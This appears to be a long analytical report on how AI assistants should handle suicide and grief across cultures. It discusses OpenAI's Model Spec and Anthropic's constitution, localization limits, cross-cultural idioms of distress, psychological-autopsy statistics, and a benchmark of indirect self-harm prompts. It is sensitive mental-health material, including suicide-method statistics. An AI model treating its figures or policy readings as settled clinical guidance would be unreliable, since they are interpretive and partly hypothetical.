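The root-level example matters where attempted suicide is a crime. If a user there admits to an attempt, the assistant should not take on the role of police by lecturing them about the law.

Businesses and users cannot change root rules, but OpenAI can. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record updates to the Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, so the October 2026 version was at least the fifth in under fourteen months. In September 2025 OpenAI placed root above system, which had previously had equal authority. Anyone auditing an assistant therefore needs to note which version of the rules was in force.

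Under its red-line principles, OpenAI rules out using its models in any deployment for severe harms such as genocide, torture and persecution, or for manipulation that undermines human autonomy. It also promises to protect privacy in every deployment. For its own consumer products, it promises easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information" and openness about the important rules. It also promises that localization in those products will not override any rule above the guideline level, apart from legal exceptions.

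Other businesses do not have to follow the principles in the consumer group, though OpenAI encourages them to. A health ministry that built its own app on an OpenAI model could therefore change more than OpenAI allows itself to change in ChatGPT, but it would still have to obey root rules and OpenAI's usage policies. OpenAI points out that users can always use its own products for a transparent version, but that does not help people in a country where ChatGPT is unavailable.

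### Neutral about euthanasia, but not about genocide

The October 2025 Spec requires the model, by default, to answer moral questions by giving relevant context, including laws, social norms and "varying cultural perspectives", without taking a stance. OpenAI's example is "Should euthanasia be legal?" The model should give a clear verdict on questions about fundamental human rights violations, and the Spec's examples are whether genocide is justified and whether slavery should be legal.

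Both parts of this rule are at the user level, so a debating coach can explicitly ask for a one-sided speech against euthanasia, and the assistant should generally write it. The October 2026 version keeps objectivity as one of its stronger defaults. According to Newsroom America, the model may take a perspective on request but should not assume a person wants one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. OpenAI had already explained in March that such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". The assistant should therefore not give a more hostile account of euthanasia just because a user has an Egyptian address, even though almost all Egyptians reject euthanasia.

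The Spec also shows how to describe an unfamiliar institution without condemning or romanticising it. A user asks what a jirga is and whether Afghans still use them. In the approved answer, the assistant describes a traditional council of elders that settles disputes, explains why communities value it, and mentions criticism that some rulings conflict with national law or human rights standards. OpenAI rejects as judgmental an answer that says modern courts should probably replace jirgas. An assistant could describe a community's mourning rules in the same way, giving its members' reasons for them along with the objections, some of which may come from members.

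The assistant can describe an institution respectfully without approving of everything it does. If a council ordered someone's death, the assistant could explain the council's authority and still condemn the order as a violation of human rights.

It is less obvious how the rule applies to the question about shame, which resembles neither euthanasia nor genocide. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new Spec's examples for having overdetermined answers that teach little about difficult cases. The older text has a more useful example, in which a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. OpenAI labels this a request for reassurance and wants the assistant to answer "Absolutely!" rather than survey the country's historical wrongs. If the user's brother has just died, her question is also closer to a request for reassurance than an invitation to debate, and a balanced account of who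 would despise him would be cruel. The student, however, needs that account. The assistant should therefore work out what kind of question it has been asked before deciding how neutral to be.

### Where neutrality is itself in dispute

OpenAI acknowledges that its approach may be controversial because the assistant may stay neutral on matters that some people consider morally wrong. It replies that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". That is a good reason for an assistant not to campaign, but deciding which questions count as open is still not neutral. For a believer who holds that only God may end a life, treating euthanasia as an open question already concedes too much. A Dutch patient with a legal right to request euthanasia may be equally annoyed if he asks for a form and is given arguments against euthanasia.

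Someone must decide which questions are closed and which call for balance, and the answer can change. Educated people once thought that balance was appropriate on slavery. A developer can support its list of closed questions by pointing to broad agreement across traditions, as Gabriel suggests, but it should present the list as a moral judgement that it is willing to defend.

Balance also depends on whose opinions count. The Spec has the model give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, but doesn't specify the population. The case for euthanasia would get about half the answer if the proportions followed British opinion, but only a sentence if they followed Egyptian opinion. OpenAI's limit on localization rules out such variation. The simplest way to respect both rules is to give the main arguments on each side the same space in every country and report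 local opinion separately as a fact.

People can also dispute the value of human agency. In some families, a dying man's children expect to decide with him or for him, and he may want them to. An assistant that keeps urging him to decide for himself would impose an ideal of independence. The assistant can instead support his agency by asking how he wants the decision made, and by accepting "my eldest son will choose" if he gives that answer freely.

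### What localization has changed so far

In February 2026 OpenAI wrote that a locally relevant assistant should reflect "cultural norms and values" as well as languages and laws. Governments had told the company that they wanted systems they could build with it, not just translations. If a government counts a particular verdict on suicide or euthanasia among its country's values, reflecting those values would conflict with the limit on localization, and in ChatGPT the limit should prevail.

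The Estonian pilot, part of OpenAI's product for educational institutions, does not test that limit. A history syllabus is much easier to localize than an answer about suicide, because a ministry can state exactly what the syllabus contains. A pilot would be more informative here if its organizers published the replies that a local and a global version gave to the same questions about death.

OpenAI's October 2026 revision added a default on following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules remain defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection. Together, these reports reasonably suggest that if people in a community avoid the word "suicide" in front of older people, the assistant can choose a gentler phrase for a family letter. That custom should not stop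 it from asking the woman at risk a plain question.

### When a state forbids information that protects life

Suppose a government bans all public discussion of suicide, including the advice to move medicines out of reach of someone in danger. OpenAI's exception for legal compliance would let a local version of ChatGPT leave that advice out. Each affected reply would include the promised notice that something was omitted, and would label anything the law required it to add, such as a warning that attempted suicide is a crime. The notice would help a researcher, who can look elsewhere, but a mother whose son has just threatened to take an overdose may not have time to search.

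The promise of access to safety-critical information supports the opposite conclusion, and OpenAI attaches no legal exception to it. Under the October 2025 Spec, the model should default to inaction when root-level rules conflict. Inaction is usually safe for an agent about to delete files, but silence could be the most dangerous reply to the mother. The new version makes this conflict more pressing. Mowshowitz reports that its explanation of the purpose of root rules puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on privacy and obeying applicable laws, and considers this a change for the worse.

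A developer could avoid taking part in the censorship by refusing to operate in such a country, but that might leave users with a state-approved assistant or with nothing. Whether to stay should depend on how far the law still lets the assistant protect users. If the law bans only the names of foreign helplines, the assistant can still ask about danger, urge the mother to stay with her son and give the local emergency number. If it forbids any reply to a suicidal person, or compels the developer to identify users who disclose attempts, the assistant endangers the people who trust it. A developer should settle these conditions before launch, because a model cannot easily work out a country's law during a conversation.

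### Anthropic's constitution and two national approaches

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. It explains the reasons behind the conduct Anthropic wants and reserves absolute prohibitions for a short list of extreme harms, such as helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties. Suicide is not on that list, so Claude is to weigh a user's wellbeing and autonomy in context. Mowshowitz similarly describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action and Anthropic's document as concerned with character and virtue.

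Claude should keep some protections for users whatever a business instructs. It should point people to emergency services or give basic safety information when life is at risk, and tell them what it cannot help with so they can seek help elsewhere. A user discussing personal struggles can ask it to stop recommending professional help if there are no signs of risk. The widow in Cairo could ask for conversation without referrals, but she would lose that option if she wrote that she wanted to join her husband.

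On divisive political and social questions, Claude should by default offer balanced information and generally keep its opinions to itself, much like ChatGPT. Under the constitution, Claude should also favour ways of acting that people with very different views could accept, an idea close to Gabriel's reading of Rawls. This approach spares Claude from deciding whether the question about shame belongs with euthanasia or with genocide, but it makes it harder for an outsider to predict the reply from the text or prove that a bad reply broke a rule.

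The Swiss universities and supercomputing centre that released the open model Apertus in September 2025 wrote a Swiss AI Charter for it. The charter draws on Swiss constitutional values, including consensus-building and respect for diversity, to guide answers on controversial topics. But Apertus was trained on text in more than a thousand languages, and a Swahili speaker who uses it gets answers shaped by Swiss values, much as a ChatGPT user gets answers shaped by American ones. A national model therefore avoids imposing foreign values only if its use is limited to its own country.

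China's interim rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, legally require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". An assistant that complies is deferring to local norms, but the state decides what those norms are, and citizens who disagree cannot opt out.

### What the assistant could adapt to

A developer that lets some behaviour vary must choose what it will depend on. Language is the easiest signal to read, but it is often misleading. If a Filipina housekeeper in Riyadh writes in Tagalog that she is ashamed of wanting to die, the assistant may give her the number of a Manila helpline that she cannot call from her phone. Her language is good evidence of how to write to her, but her location determines which laws apply and which emergency services can reach her.

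Location is better evidence about which laws and emergency numbers apply, but it can be wrong. A man whose government blocks the assistant may reach it through a VPN, which makes his device appear to be in another country. If he appears to be in Amsterdam, the assistant could give him a Dutch emergency number and an account of Dutch euthanasia law, neither of which would help him.

The user's own words are the best evidence of her values, but an assistant can misuse them. If she once asked for a Catholic view of suicide to help her daughter with homework, and the assistant stored that as a lasting preference, it might answer her from Catholic doctrine a year later, when her brother dies. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains how the October 2026 Spec addresses this problem. A request made in one setting should not become a permanent preference unless the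 user says so, and the model should distinguish what she told it from what it inferred. Inferred preferences may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority.

The model also should not use information merely because it has it. In one of the Spec's examples, a woman has told the model she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. By the same reasoning, it should leave a widow's account of her grief out of an email to her employer.

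The assistant can also misread explicit statements. If a user writes that suicide is honourable in his culture and that the assistant should respect this, he may be describing a belief, testing the assistant or asking for permission to die. The assistant can accept his account of his culture and still ask about his safety. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in the new Spec that warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. By asking him, the assistant can avoid that mistake without treating his statement as an instruction to ignore the danger.

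A business may also have good reasons to vary the behaviour of the model it deploys. A Catholic hospital might instruct its assistant to answer moral questions from Catholic teaching. The October 2025 Spec generally allows this, though OpenAI concedes, in discussing a similar example about affirmative action, that the user may not know the business has replaced the neutral default. A Hindu patient who asks the hospital's assistant whether suicide is shameful could mistake Catholic doctrine for general medical advice. The hospital should therefore state on the screen that the assistant answers moral questions from Catholic teaching.

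A business can also cause harm by limiting the topics its assistant may discuss. In another of the Spec's examples, a recipe app's assistant politely declines to discuss sports news because the business wants it to keep to cooking. If a user of that app writes that he cannot face another day, declining in the same way would be indefensible. A developer that supplies models to other businesses needs a rule that overrides such restrictions when life may be at risk.

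Location is useful only for law and services, language only for the wording of a reply, and the user's own statements only for values. The business can set the scope and tone. When the signals conflict, the assistant should ask or state its assumption. According to Cornelißen, the new Spec also recommends this for unclear or sensitive matters. The assistant needs to ask the Filipina housekeeper only one question, "Which country are you in right now?", before giving her a number.

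Behaviours can reasonably be sorted by how serious a mistake would be. A rule should be fixed if breaking it could lead to a death, or could leave users unable to tell that they are missing something. A default is suitable where reasonable people differ and the user can correct a wrong guess in her next message. If a question has a checkable answer that depends on place, the assistant should look it up rather than make a moral assumption. On some points the table is stricter than OpenAI's Spec, which lets explicit instructions override truthfulness.

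| Behaviour | Category | What may still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Never encouraging a person to kill herself | Fixed rule | The wording |
| Taking signs of danger equally seriously in every country and language | Fixed rule | How directly the assistant asks |
| Never telling a person at risk, or a mourner, that she or the dead person is shameful | Fixed rule | The assistant may explain what a religion teaches if she asks |
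| Disclosing that it is withholding information | Fixed rule | The reason it gives |
| Offering emergency help whatever subject a business has set | Fixed rule | Which service it names |
| Taking no side on whether euthanasia should be legal | Default | A user may explicitly request a one-sided argument |
| Answering without assuming a religion | Default | A user may choose a religious perspective, and a business may if it discloses this |
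| Formality, euphemisms, and suggestions to involve family or clergy | Default | The user's wishes, then local custom |
| Whether assisted dying is legal and whether attempted suicide is a crime | Fact to look up locally | The jurisdiction and the date |
| Emergency numbers and helplines | Fact to look up locally | Where the person at risk is now |
| Customary mourning periods and rites | Fact to look up locally | The user's community, and whether she follows its customs |

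## Recognising suicidal distress across cultures

An assistant must recognise signs of danger in every language before it can take them equally seriously. Psychiatrists also find these signs hard to recognise in patients from other cultures, because people differ in how they describe despair and whether they describe it at all.

### How clinicians ask about unfamiliar distress

Arthur Kleinman, an American psychiatrist and anthropologist, argued in the 1970s that doctors should ask for each patient's explanatory model, which is the patient's own account of what is wrong, why it began when it did, how serious it is and what would help. Doctors have explanatory models too, and treatment can fail because nobody notices that the two differ. If the student in Seoul sees his trouble as a debt to his parents that he can never repay, he will not think advice about low mood applies to him.

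Kleinman also warned against the category fallacy, taking a diagnosis from one culture, applying it in another, and treating the number of cases found as proof that the diagnosis is valid there. Suppose a researcher translates an American depression questionnaire into Korean and finds that 5 per cent of people score highly. This shows that some Koreans have those symptoms, but not that the symptoms belong together in Korea or that people there regard them as an illness.

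His own research in China shows why neither vocabulary is enough. In the early 1980s he examined 100 patients in Hunan whom Chinese doctors had diagnosed with neurasthenia, a condition of exhaustion, headaches and poor sleep. Eighty-seven met American criteria for major depression, though many complained mainly of physical symptoms. An assistant that looked only for sadness would have missed many of these patients, and telling them they were depressed might have lost their trust.

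The anthropologist Mark Nichter introduced the term "idioms of distress" after studying the phrases and behaviour of high-caste women in rural India. Sadri-Gerrior, Shivakumar and Rouleau (2026), in *Cultural Considerations in Suicide Risk Assessment with Immigrant and Refugee Populations*, give the example of patients who describe depression as a squeezing of the heart. They also discuss "hidden ideators", who have suicidal thoughts but do not volunteer them. Experts interviewed for *You wished the ground would open and swallow you up* said that some Asian American and Pacific Islander veterans express suicidal distress as physical complaints.

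Using the patient's own idiom can also reduce shame. In Nepal, many people associate trauma with bad karma and so blame the sufferer. *Still Standing Inside*, a study of a Namibian idiom, cites work in Nepal in which naming the local idiom alongside a Western explanation of post-traumatic stress reduced this stigma. According to *Communication about distress and well-being*, people may also withdraw from consultations when a professional's terms do not match their own, and someone talking to an assistant can do so by closing the chat.

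Since 2013, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, has included a Cultural Formulation Interview of 16 questions. They cover how the patient defines the problem, what they think caused it, who helps or makes it worse, what they have already tried, and what help they want now. One question is how the patient would describe the problem to family or friends, since this may differ from what they tell a doctor.

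An assistant should not ask someone in distress all 16 of the interview's questions, but it can borrow one or two. It must also ask about suicide, because the interview's questions are about what a problem means to the patient, not how much danger they are in.

### A cultural model of suicide

In 2010 Joyce Chu, a psychologist at Palo Alto University in California, and three colleagues proposed a model of how culture affects suicide risk. They collected 240 research findings about risk in American ethnic and sexual minorities and sorted 228 of them, or 95 per cent, into four factors:

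- Cultural sanctions are beliefs about whether suicide is acceptable and how shameful it is.
- Idioms of distress include how people express suicidal thoughts, whether they disclose them, and what methods they use.
- Minority stress comes from discrimination, social disadvantage and the strain of adapting to a majority culture.
- Social discord means conflict with family, community or friends, or a lack of support from them.

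The 95 per cent figure measures how well the categories fit the literature, so it does not mean that the four factors predict 95 per cent of suicides.

Chu's group turned the model into a questionnaire, the Cultural Assessment of Risk for Suicide (CARS). Bongar, Pardo and colleagues (2013), in *A tool for the culturally competent assessment of suicide*, gave it to 950 adults and settled on 39 items in eight groups. Scores distinguished people who had attempted suicide from those who had not. Members of minorities reported more of the cultural risk factors than others, but the differences were small, so the questions may be useful for people in the majority too.

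Chu, Hoeflein and colleagues tested a quicker, 14-item version on 485 adults and suggested that a score above 38.5 should prompt a fuller assessment. *The Cultural Assessment of Risk for Suicide (CARS)*, a 2025 guide for clinicians from the American Board of Professional Psychology, gives the threshold as 37.5, so a score of 38 would prompt a fuller assessment under the guide's threshold but not under the original one.

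The guide's fictional patient, a young Japanese-American woman, sees a doctor about headaches with no medical cause. She mentions sometimes wanting to disappear, but doesn't reveal that she has thought about a method of suicide until someone asks her directly.

In *Cultural versus classic risk and protective factors for suicide*, Chu, Robinett and colleagues measured how much cultural factors add to the classic ones among 322 adults from ethnic, sexual and gender minorities. The classic factors (hopelessness, depression and reasons for living) explained 17 per cent of the variance in suicide attempts, and cultural factors explained a further 8 per cent, which is a substantial addition. But the classic factors correctly identified 14.1 per cent of those who had attempted suicide and the cultural factors another 8.5 per cent, so together they missed about three-quarters.

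The questionnaire may also need rebuilding for each group. *Establishing the Validity of a Cultural Assessment of Suicide Risks* reports that when researchers gave 13 of the short version's items to 381 Black American adolescents, the answers fell into four groups instead of eight. Differences are likely to be larger outside North America. The student in Seoul belongs to his country's majority, so questions about discrimination and immigration may tell a clinician little about him. *The imperative for culturally specific suicide prevention models beyond the Western gaze* argues that Western suicide prevention assumes a self-contained individual, while many East Asians understand themselves through their families. On that view, the student may be speaking about himself as directly as he can when he mentions his parents.

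A developer should therefore treat the model as a list of subjects to ask about. Nobody has shown that its scores would be valid if an assistant estimated them from a chat.

### How often mental illness precedes suicide

If nearly everyone who died by suicide had been depressed, a system that recognised depression in every language would find most people at risk. Much of the evidence on how common depression was among them comes from psychological autopsies, in which researchers interview the relatives and friends of someone who has died to reconstruct the person's health and last weeks. In most studies, researchers then ask the same questions about a comparison group, often living neighbours of the same age and sex.

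Studies in high-income countries typically report that 80 to 90 per cent of people who died by suicide had a psychiatric disorder. Knipe, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Psychiatric morbidity and suicidal behaviour in low- and middle-income countries*, pooled the best studies from poorer countries and estimated 58 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 46 to 71). There were only six, covering 1,798 deaths in China, India and Indonesia. Their estimates ranged from 30 per cent in the Chinese province of Shandong to 80 per cent in Bali, a wider gap than the one between the averages for rich and poor countries.

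*Risk factors for suicide in rural south India* (2010) found that only 2 per cent of those who died by suicide had had a major depressive episode. Thirty-seven per cent had a psychiatric diagnosis, most often alcohol dependence or an adjustment disorder, which is a strong reaction to a stressful event. Continuing stress, chronic pain, living alone and the recent end of a relationship all raised the risk. *Psychological autopsy of 101 suicide cases from northwest region of India* (Chavan, Singh and colleagues, 2008) covered the northern city of Chandigarh and its surroundings. It found psychiatric illness in about a third of cases and social or personal stress in 60 per cent.

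Conflict shortly before death is a risk factor for suicide in China as well. In *Risk factors for suicide in China*, Phillips, Yang and colleagues (2002) interviewed the families and associates of 519 people who died by suicide and of others who died from injuries. Depressive symptoms were the strongest predictor of suicide, but a severe conflict with another person in the last two days of life also raised the risk.

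Such a crisis is more dangerous if the person has something lethal within reach. Pesticides account for 0.9 per cent of suicides in Europe and 48.3 per cent in the Western Pacific region, according to figures cited in *Self-poisoning with pesticides in Jiangsu Province, China*. The national survey *Suicide mortality in India* found that about half of India's suicide deaths in 2010 were from poisoning, mainly with pesticides. Methods also vary within India, and hanging was the most common in the Chandigarh study.

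The evidence does not support a neat division between impulsive suicide in Asia and suicide caused by illness in the West. For example, *Completed Suicide with Violent and Non-Violent Methods in Rural Shandong, China* classed 62 of 199 deaths as impulsive, but the researchers had chosen the cut-off so that about a third would qualify.

### Whether measurement explains the difference

Psychological autopsies may undercount mental illness in poorer countries. Relatives may not recognise an illness that no doctor diagnosed, or may hide it out of shame. *Relationship between impulsivity and suicide among the rural elderly in China* lists faulty memory, biased samples and the lack of a standard procedure among the method's weaknesses. Knipe's group adds that diagnostic criteria may miss symptoms that people express in culturally specific ways, in which case the category fallacy has produced a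 falsely low figure.

*Factors associated with suicide risk among Chinese adults*, a study that did not depend on relatives' memories, suggests that part of the difference is real. It covers 512,715 people who answered questions about their health between 2004 and 2008, 520 of whom died by suicide over the next decade or so. Mental disorder raised the risk, but by less than studies in rich countries report. However, the study may have missed some cases of mental disorder, because people may have concealed an illness at the first interview or developed one later.

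The newest review puts the role of illness in poorer countries somewhat higher. In *Population attributable fractions of psychiatric disorders for suicide*, Arafat, Arya and colleagues (2026) estimated what share of suicides would not happen if nobody had a psychiatric disorder, assuming that the disorders cause the deaths. The formula is P(OR − 1) ÷ [1 + P(OR − 1)], where P is the share of the population with a disorder, here 13.1 per cent, and OR is the odds ratio, which compares the odds of suicide with and without a disorder. The published result of 62.1 per cent implies an odds ratio of about 13.5, since 0.131 × 12.5 ≈ 1.64 and 1.64 ÷ 2.64 ≈ 0.62.

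By the same numbers, about 67 per cent of those who died had a disorder, which is within the range Knipe's group gave. These numbers may be too high, because studies that found no link seem less likely to have been published. No eligible study existed for 119 of the 127 low- and middle-income countries. The Western figure is also uncertain. Arafat and colleagues cite a recent review of middle-aged adults, mainly in rich countries, that found a disorder in only 58 per cent of suicides.

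The true difference is probably smaller than the traditional figures suggest, but a developer can act without knowing its exact size. A detector trained on the language of depression will miss people who have no disorder, and also people who have one but describe it as headaches, family trouble or debt. The developer therefore has to train the system to notice a recent quarrel, a humiliation, a financial collapse or a dangerous substance within reach, whether or not the person mentions feeling sad.

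### Testing models on indirect messages

*VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests how models reply to indirect messages. It contains 10,003 prompts about suicide, self-harm and distress. About nine in ten came from public posts in Singapore and the rest from existing research collections. Some prompts keep the wording of a forum post, apart from changes to protect the writer's identity. Language models rewrote the others as an opening message to a counselling chatbot, a search query or an answer on an intake form, each in the voice of an invented person.

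Ten mental health practitioners and developers helped design the labels. They pointed out code words young people use, such as "sewer slide" for suicide and "barcode" for self-harm scars, which a system that recognises only clinical terms would miss.

The researchers label what a message means separately from how a helper should respond. They classify its intent as harmless, distressed, self-injury without a wish to die, or suicidal. Suicidal intent has five levels, from a wish to be dead without thoughts of killing oneself up to a plan the person intends to carry out or a past attempt. Another label records why the person seems to be writing, for instance to seek relief or to get a response from somebody. The labels for the reply, several of which can apply at once, are clarifying, validating, advising, calming, refusing, and directing the person to other help.

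Three peer-support workers and three clinicians labelled the same 30 cases and often disagreed. The researchers measured the overlap between two people's labels by dividing the number both chose by the number at least one of them chose. If one person chose "clarify" and "validate" and the other chose "validate" and "advise", the overlap would be one label in three, or 0.33. The average overlap was 0.507 among peer-support workers and 0.545 among clinicians.

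Members of each group agreed more about whether a person was in danger than about what to do. Agreement on whether a message showed suicidal intent was 0.898 in both groups, on a scale that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. Among the peer-support workers, agreement was only 0.069 on whether to give advice and 0.231 on whether to direct the person elsewhere. Clinicians also had trouble agreeing on where ordinary unhappiness becomes distress (0.248). These figures are imprecise because there were so few cases, but they suggest that a developer should be wary of any test with a single correct reply.

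There were too many prompts (10,000) for six people to label, so the researchers built an automated imitation of each person. One peer-support worker's imitation classed 55 per cent of the prompts as harmless, while one clinician's classed 27 per cent as harmless.

Tan's group then collected replies to 2,001 of the prompts from Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT 5.6 Terra, GLM 5.2 and Grok 4.3. Three other models judged whether each reply was appropriate and did everything that a given imitation recommended. The same GPT 5.6 Terra replies met this standard 64.8 per cent of the time when judged against one peer-support worker's imitation and 90.5 per cent against another's. With the model instructed to act as a clinician, the range was 37.0 to 77.7 per cent. Some of this variation arose because certain imitations recommended more things for each reply.

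The models offered comfort more reliably than they asked clarifying questions. They provided support or validation 90.5 to 99.9 per cent of the time when an imitation called for it, but asked a clarifying question 60.0 to 82.5 per cent of the time when one was needed. This is a serious weakness when a message is indirect, because a warm reply to the student in Seoul does not establish whether he wants to die.

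The scores are only a rough guide to safety. No human practitioner rated the models' replies, and the imitations agreed with one another more than the people had, particularly about advice. Gemini 3.5 Flash helped produce the recommended answers and was one of the three judges. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewritten prompts and estimated that about 10 per cent no longer matched the severity of the original. The test covers only the first reply and leaves out the classifiers and crisis banners of finished products. A developer could still reuse the method with Korean or Egyptian practitioners and messages, and have people score some of the replies.

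### What error rates mean for a million users

Even a very accurate classifier makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose one million people use an assistant and 0.15 per cent of them, or 1,500, are at risk. The classifier flags 90 per cent of those at risk (its sensitivity) and leaves 99 per cent of everyone else unflagged (its specificity).

It flags 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk and misses 150. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 998,500, which is 9,985 people. About 12 per cent of its 11,335 alerts are therefore right. The table shows this case and three others, each for a million users.

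| Sensitivity | Specificity | At risk and missed | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 60% | 99% | 600 | 9,985 | 8% |
| 90% | 97% | 150 | 29,955 | 4% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 150 | 999 | 57% |

If sensitivity is 60 per cent in another language, the classifier misses 600 people there rather than 150. The developer could make it flag weaker signals in that language until it missed only 150. If that lowered specificity to 97 per cent, as in the third row, the number of false alerts would triple. Protecting people equally may therefore mean more false alerts in some languages until the developer improves the classifier.

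These error rates are invented, but sensitivity could plausibly differ between languages. In *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026) tested older models on posts that other researchers had labelled for suicidal thoughts. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of cases a system finds with the share of its alerts that are right, and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4o's best scores were 0.94 in Portuguese, 0.91 in Thai, 0.89 in Arabic and 0.84 in Spanish. The collections differed in size and labelling, so language may not explain the gaps. Translating the posts into English and back lowered all four scores by 0.07. Models' judgements of severity can also differ between English and Chinese.

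Clinical questionnaires make large errors too. The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale covers suicidal thoughts and behaviour in order of seriousness and is available in more than 140 languages. An online Spanish version gave reasonably consistent results among 3,645 Mexican adults, according to *The Columbia-suicide severity rating scale*. But *Psychometric reevaluation of the C-SSRS* (2021) followed high-risk patients for six months after they left hospital and found that the scale had a sensitivity of about 69 per cent for later suicidal behaviour and a specificity of 65 to 67 per cent. Predicting behaviour months ahead is harder than recognising a present crisis, but a test with that specificity would wrongly flag more than 325,000 of the million users.

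If only about one alert in eight is right, an alert is a good reason to ask a question but not to call the police. The calculation also depends on someone knowing who the 1,500 people are. Experts can disagree about whether a message is harmless, so a developer that publishes a sensitivity figure should also say who decided which cases counted.

### Telling ordinary talk of death from danger

An assistant can miss a suicidal person if it takes an indirect statement at face value. A farmer in Punjab who writes "After tonight my family will not have to worry about the loan" has not mentioned death or sadness. He may have found a buyer for his land, or he may intend to die that night.

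The opposite mistake is to treat ordinary speech as a crisis. Koreans routinely say they are so hungry or tired they will die. A Lebanese grandmother may tell a child "may you bury me", an endearment that means she hopes never to live without him. Muslims respond to news of a death by saying that we belong to God and return to him, and many Christians speak of going home to the Lord. Someone who receives a crisis notice after using one of these phrases may conclude that the assistant regards their language or faith as a symptom, and may ignore a later one when they need it.

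An assistant can't rely on a list of harmless phrases, because people in danger use them too. A Korean man who always says he is dying of tiredness may one day be suicidal when he says it. Sadri-Gerrior and colleagues warn clinicians against "othering" patients by seeing only their culture, and an assistant would do this if it dismissed a statement because people from the speaker's country talk that way. Details such as a date, a farewell, a recent loss or a change from how the person usually writes are more informative than the phrase itself.

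The questions below, all for invented messages, use the person's own words to separate the two meanings.

| Message | Ordinary meaning | Dangerous meaning | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Their lives would be easier without me" | Guilt about the cost of his studies | He wants to die | "Do you mean if you moved out, or if you were dead?" |
| "Every night I ask God to take me to my husband" | Prayer and hope of reunion | She is thinking of ending her life | "Are you leaving the time to God, or have you thought of ending your life yourself?" |
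| "After tonight they will not have to worry about the loan" | He has found the money | He plans to die tonight | "What is going to happen tonight? Are you thinking of killing yourself?" |
| "My head has hurt for months and no doctor can help" | A physical illness | Despair that she expresses through her body | "What was going on in your life when it started? Has it ever made you wish you were dead?" |
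| "I'm so hungry I'm going to die" | Hunger | None, without other signs | Nothing |

The widow's message is hard to interpret, even for a careful reader. A wish to be dead is the lowest level of suicidal intent in VEILED-SH, and her prayer could count as one, although it may be entirely conventional in her community. The assistant need not decide from one sentence whether the prayer is an expression of faith or a sign of danger. It can ask her, and believe her if she says that only God decides such things and that she is looking forward to her granddaughter's wedding.

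If the answer suggests danger, the assistant can ask further questions in the order used by the Columbia scale. After asking about a wish to be dead, it asks whether the person has thought about killing themselves. If so, it asks whether they have thought about how, whether they intend to act, and whether they have worked out a plan. It should also ask about past attempts and anything they have done to prepare, even if they deny having such thoughts now. It can stop asking these questions once it is clear they need urgent help.

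The assistant can also borrow from Kleinman and the Cultural Formulation Interview and ask "What do you think is causing this?" and "What would you tell your family was wrong?" The person may then mention a debt or a quarrel that a question about mood would not bring out. If a relative may be reading the screen, the assistant can ask "Can you talk freely right now?"

Suppose the more accurate classifier flags 11,335 of the million users, and the assistant asks each of them a direct question. If 80 per cent of those at risk admit it, and 5 per cent of the others give an answer that sounds like danger, 1,080 people at risk and about 500 others remain flagged. Asking would therefore raise the share of correct alerts from 12 to 68 per cent.

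But 270 people at risk have said no, and some of them will be hiding suicidal thoughts that clinicians also struggle to detect. The assistant should accept a denial without arguing, but ask again if the person later gives away a pet or asks how to word a goodbye.

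## Responding to a person at risk of suicide

Suppose the student in Seoul tells the assistant that he does mean dead. To help him through the next few minutes, the assistant should acknowledge what he said, ask how immediate the danger is, withhold any information about methods, encourage him to involve another person, name a service he can reach, and stay in the conversation. These steps can be the same everywhere, but the helpline, the law and the people he can safely tell depend on where he is.

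### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI forbids its models to encourage or enable self-harm. This is a root-level rule, so no business or user can switch it off. The rule also applies when a user hasn't said they are at risk. In one example, a user who has lost his job and can't pay his rent asks where to buy a rope. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model sympathises and then mentions hardware stores.

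A separate section covers how to talk to someone in distress. The model should acknowledge the person's feelings and offer resources, ideally ones for the person's location. It should not diagnose, recommend medication or pretend to know what the person is going through, and it "should never change or quit the conversation". OpenAI placed this section at the user level, where explicit instructions can override it. A business could therefore argue that its app may end a conversation with a suicidal user as long as the app does not encourage self-harm, so the rule against quitting would be safer at root level.

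The sample replies in the Spec are weaker than its rules. When an American user writes that he might actually kill himself, the approved reply offers sympathy, suggests contacting someone he trusts and lists two crisis services, but it does not ask whether he has a plan or has already hurt himself. Another approved reply gives the American number, 988, and tells people elsewhere to check with their local health services, so a person in danger outside the United States has to search for help.

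Under Anthropic's protocol, Claude should respond with empathy and refer the person to trained helpers and to people they trust. The protocol does not specify what Claude should ask about a suicide plan or its timing. A crisis banner also appears, including when someone asks how to help another person. It lists 988 and a text line for users in the United States, and links users elsewhere to ThroughLine's directory. Anthropic is also working with IASP, which is gathering clinicians, researchers and people who have had suicidal thoughts to advise on Claude's training, product design and testing.

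### Asking about immediate danger

Studies have found little evidence for the common fear that a direct question will put the idea of suicide into someone's head. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2014 and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people whom researchers had asked about suicide. In a 2005 trial by Gould and colleagues, more than 2,000 American high-school students filled in a survey with or without questions about suicide, and those who were asked were no more distressed than the others. None of these studies involved an AI assistant, but they give a developer little reason to have an assistant avoid the question.

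*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) describes a method called QPR, for "question, persuade, refer", which crisis services teach to people with no clinical training. A volunteer asks whether the person is thinking of hurting themselves and has a plan, persuades them to accept help, and directs them to it. Someone consulted for the primer asked whether chatbots could do this. The role suits an assistant better than that of therapist because it ends with a human taking over.

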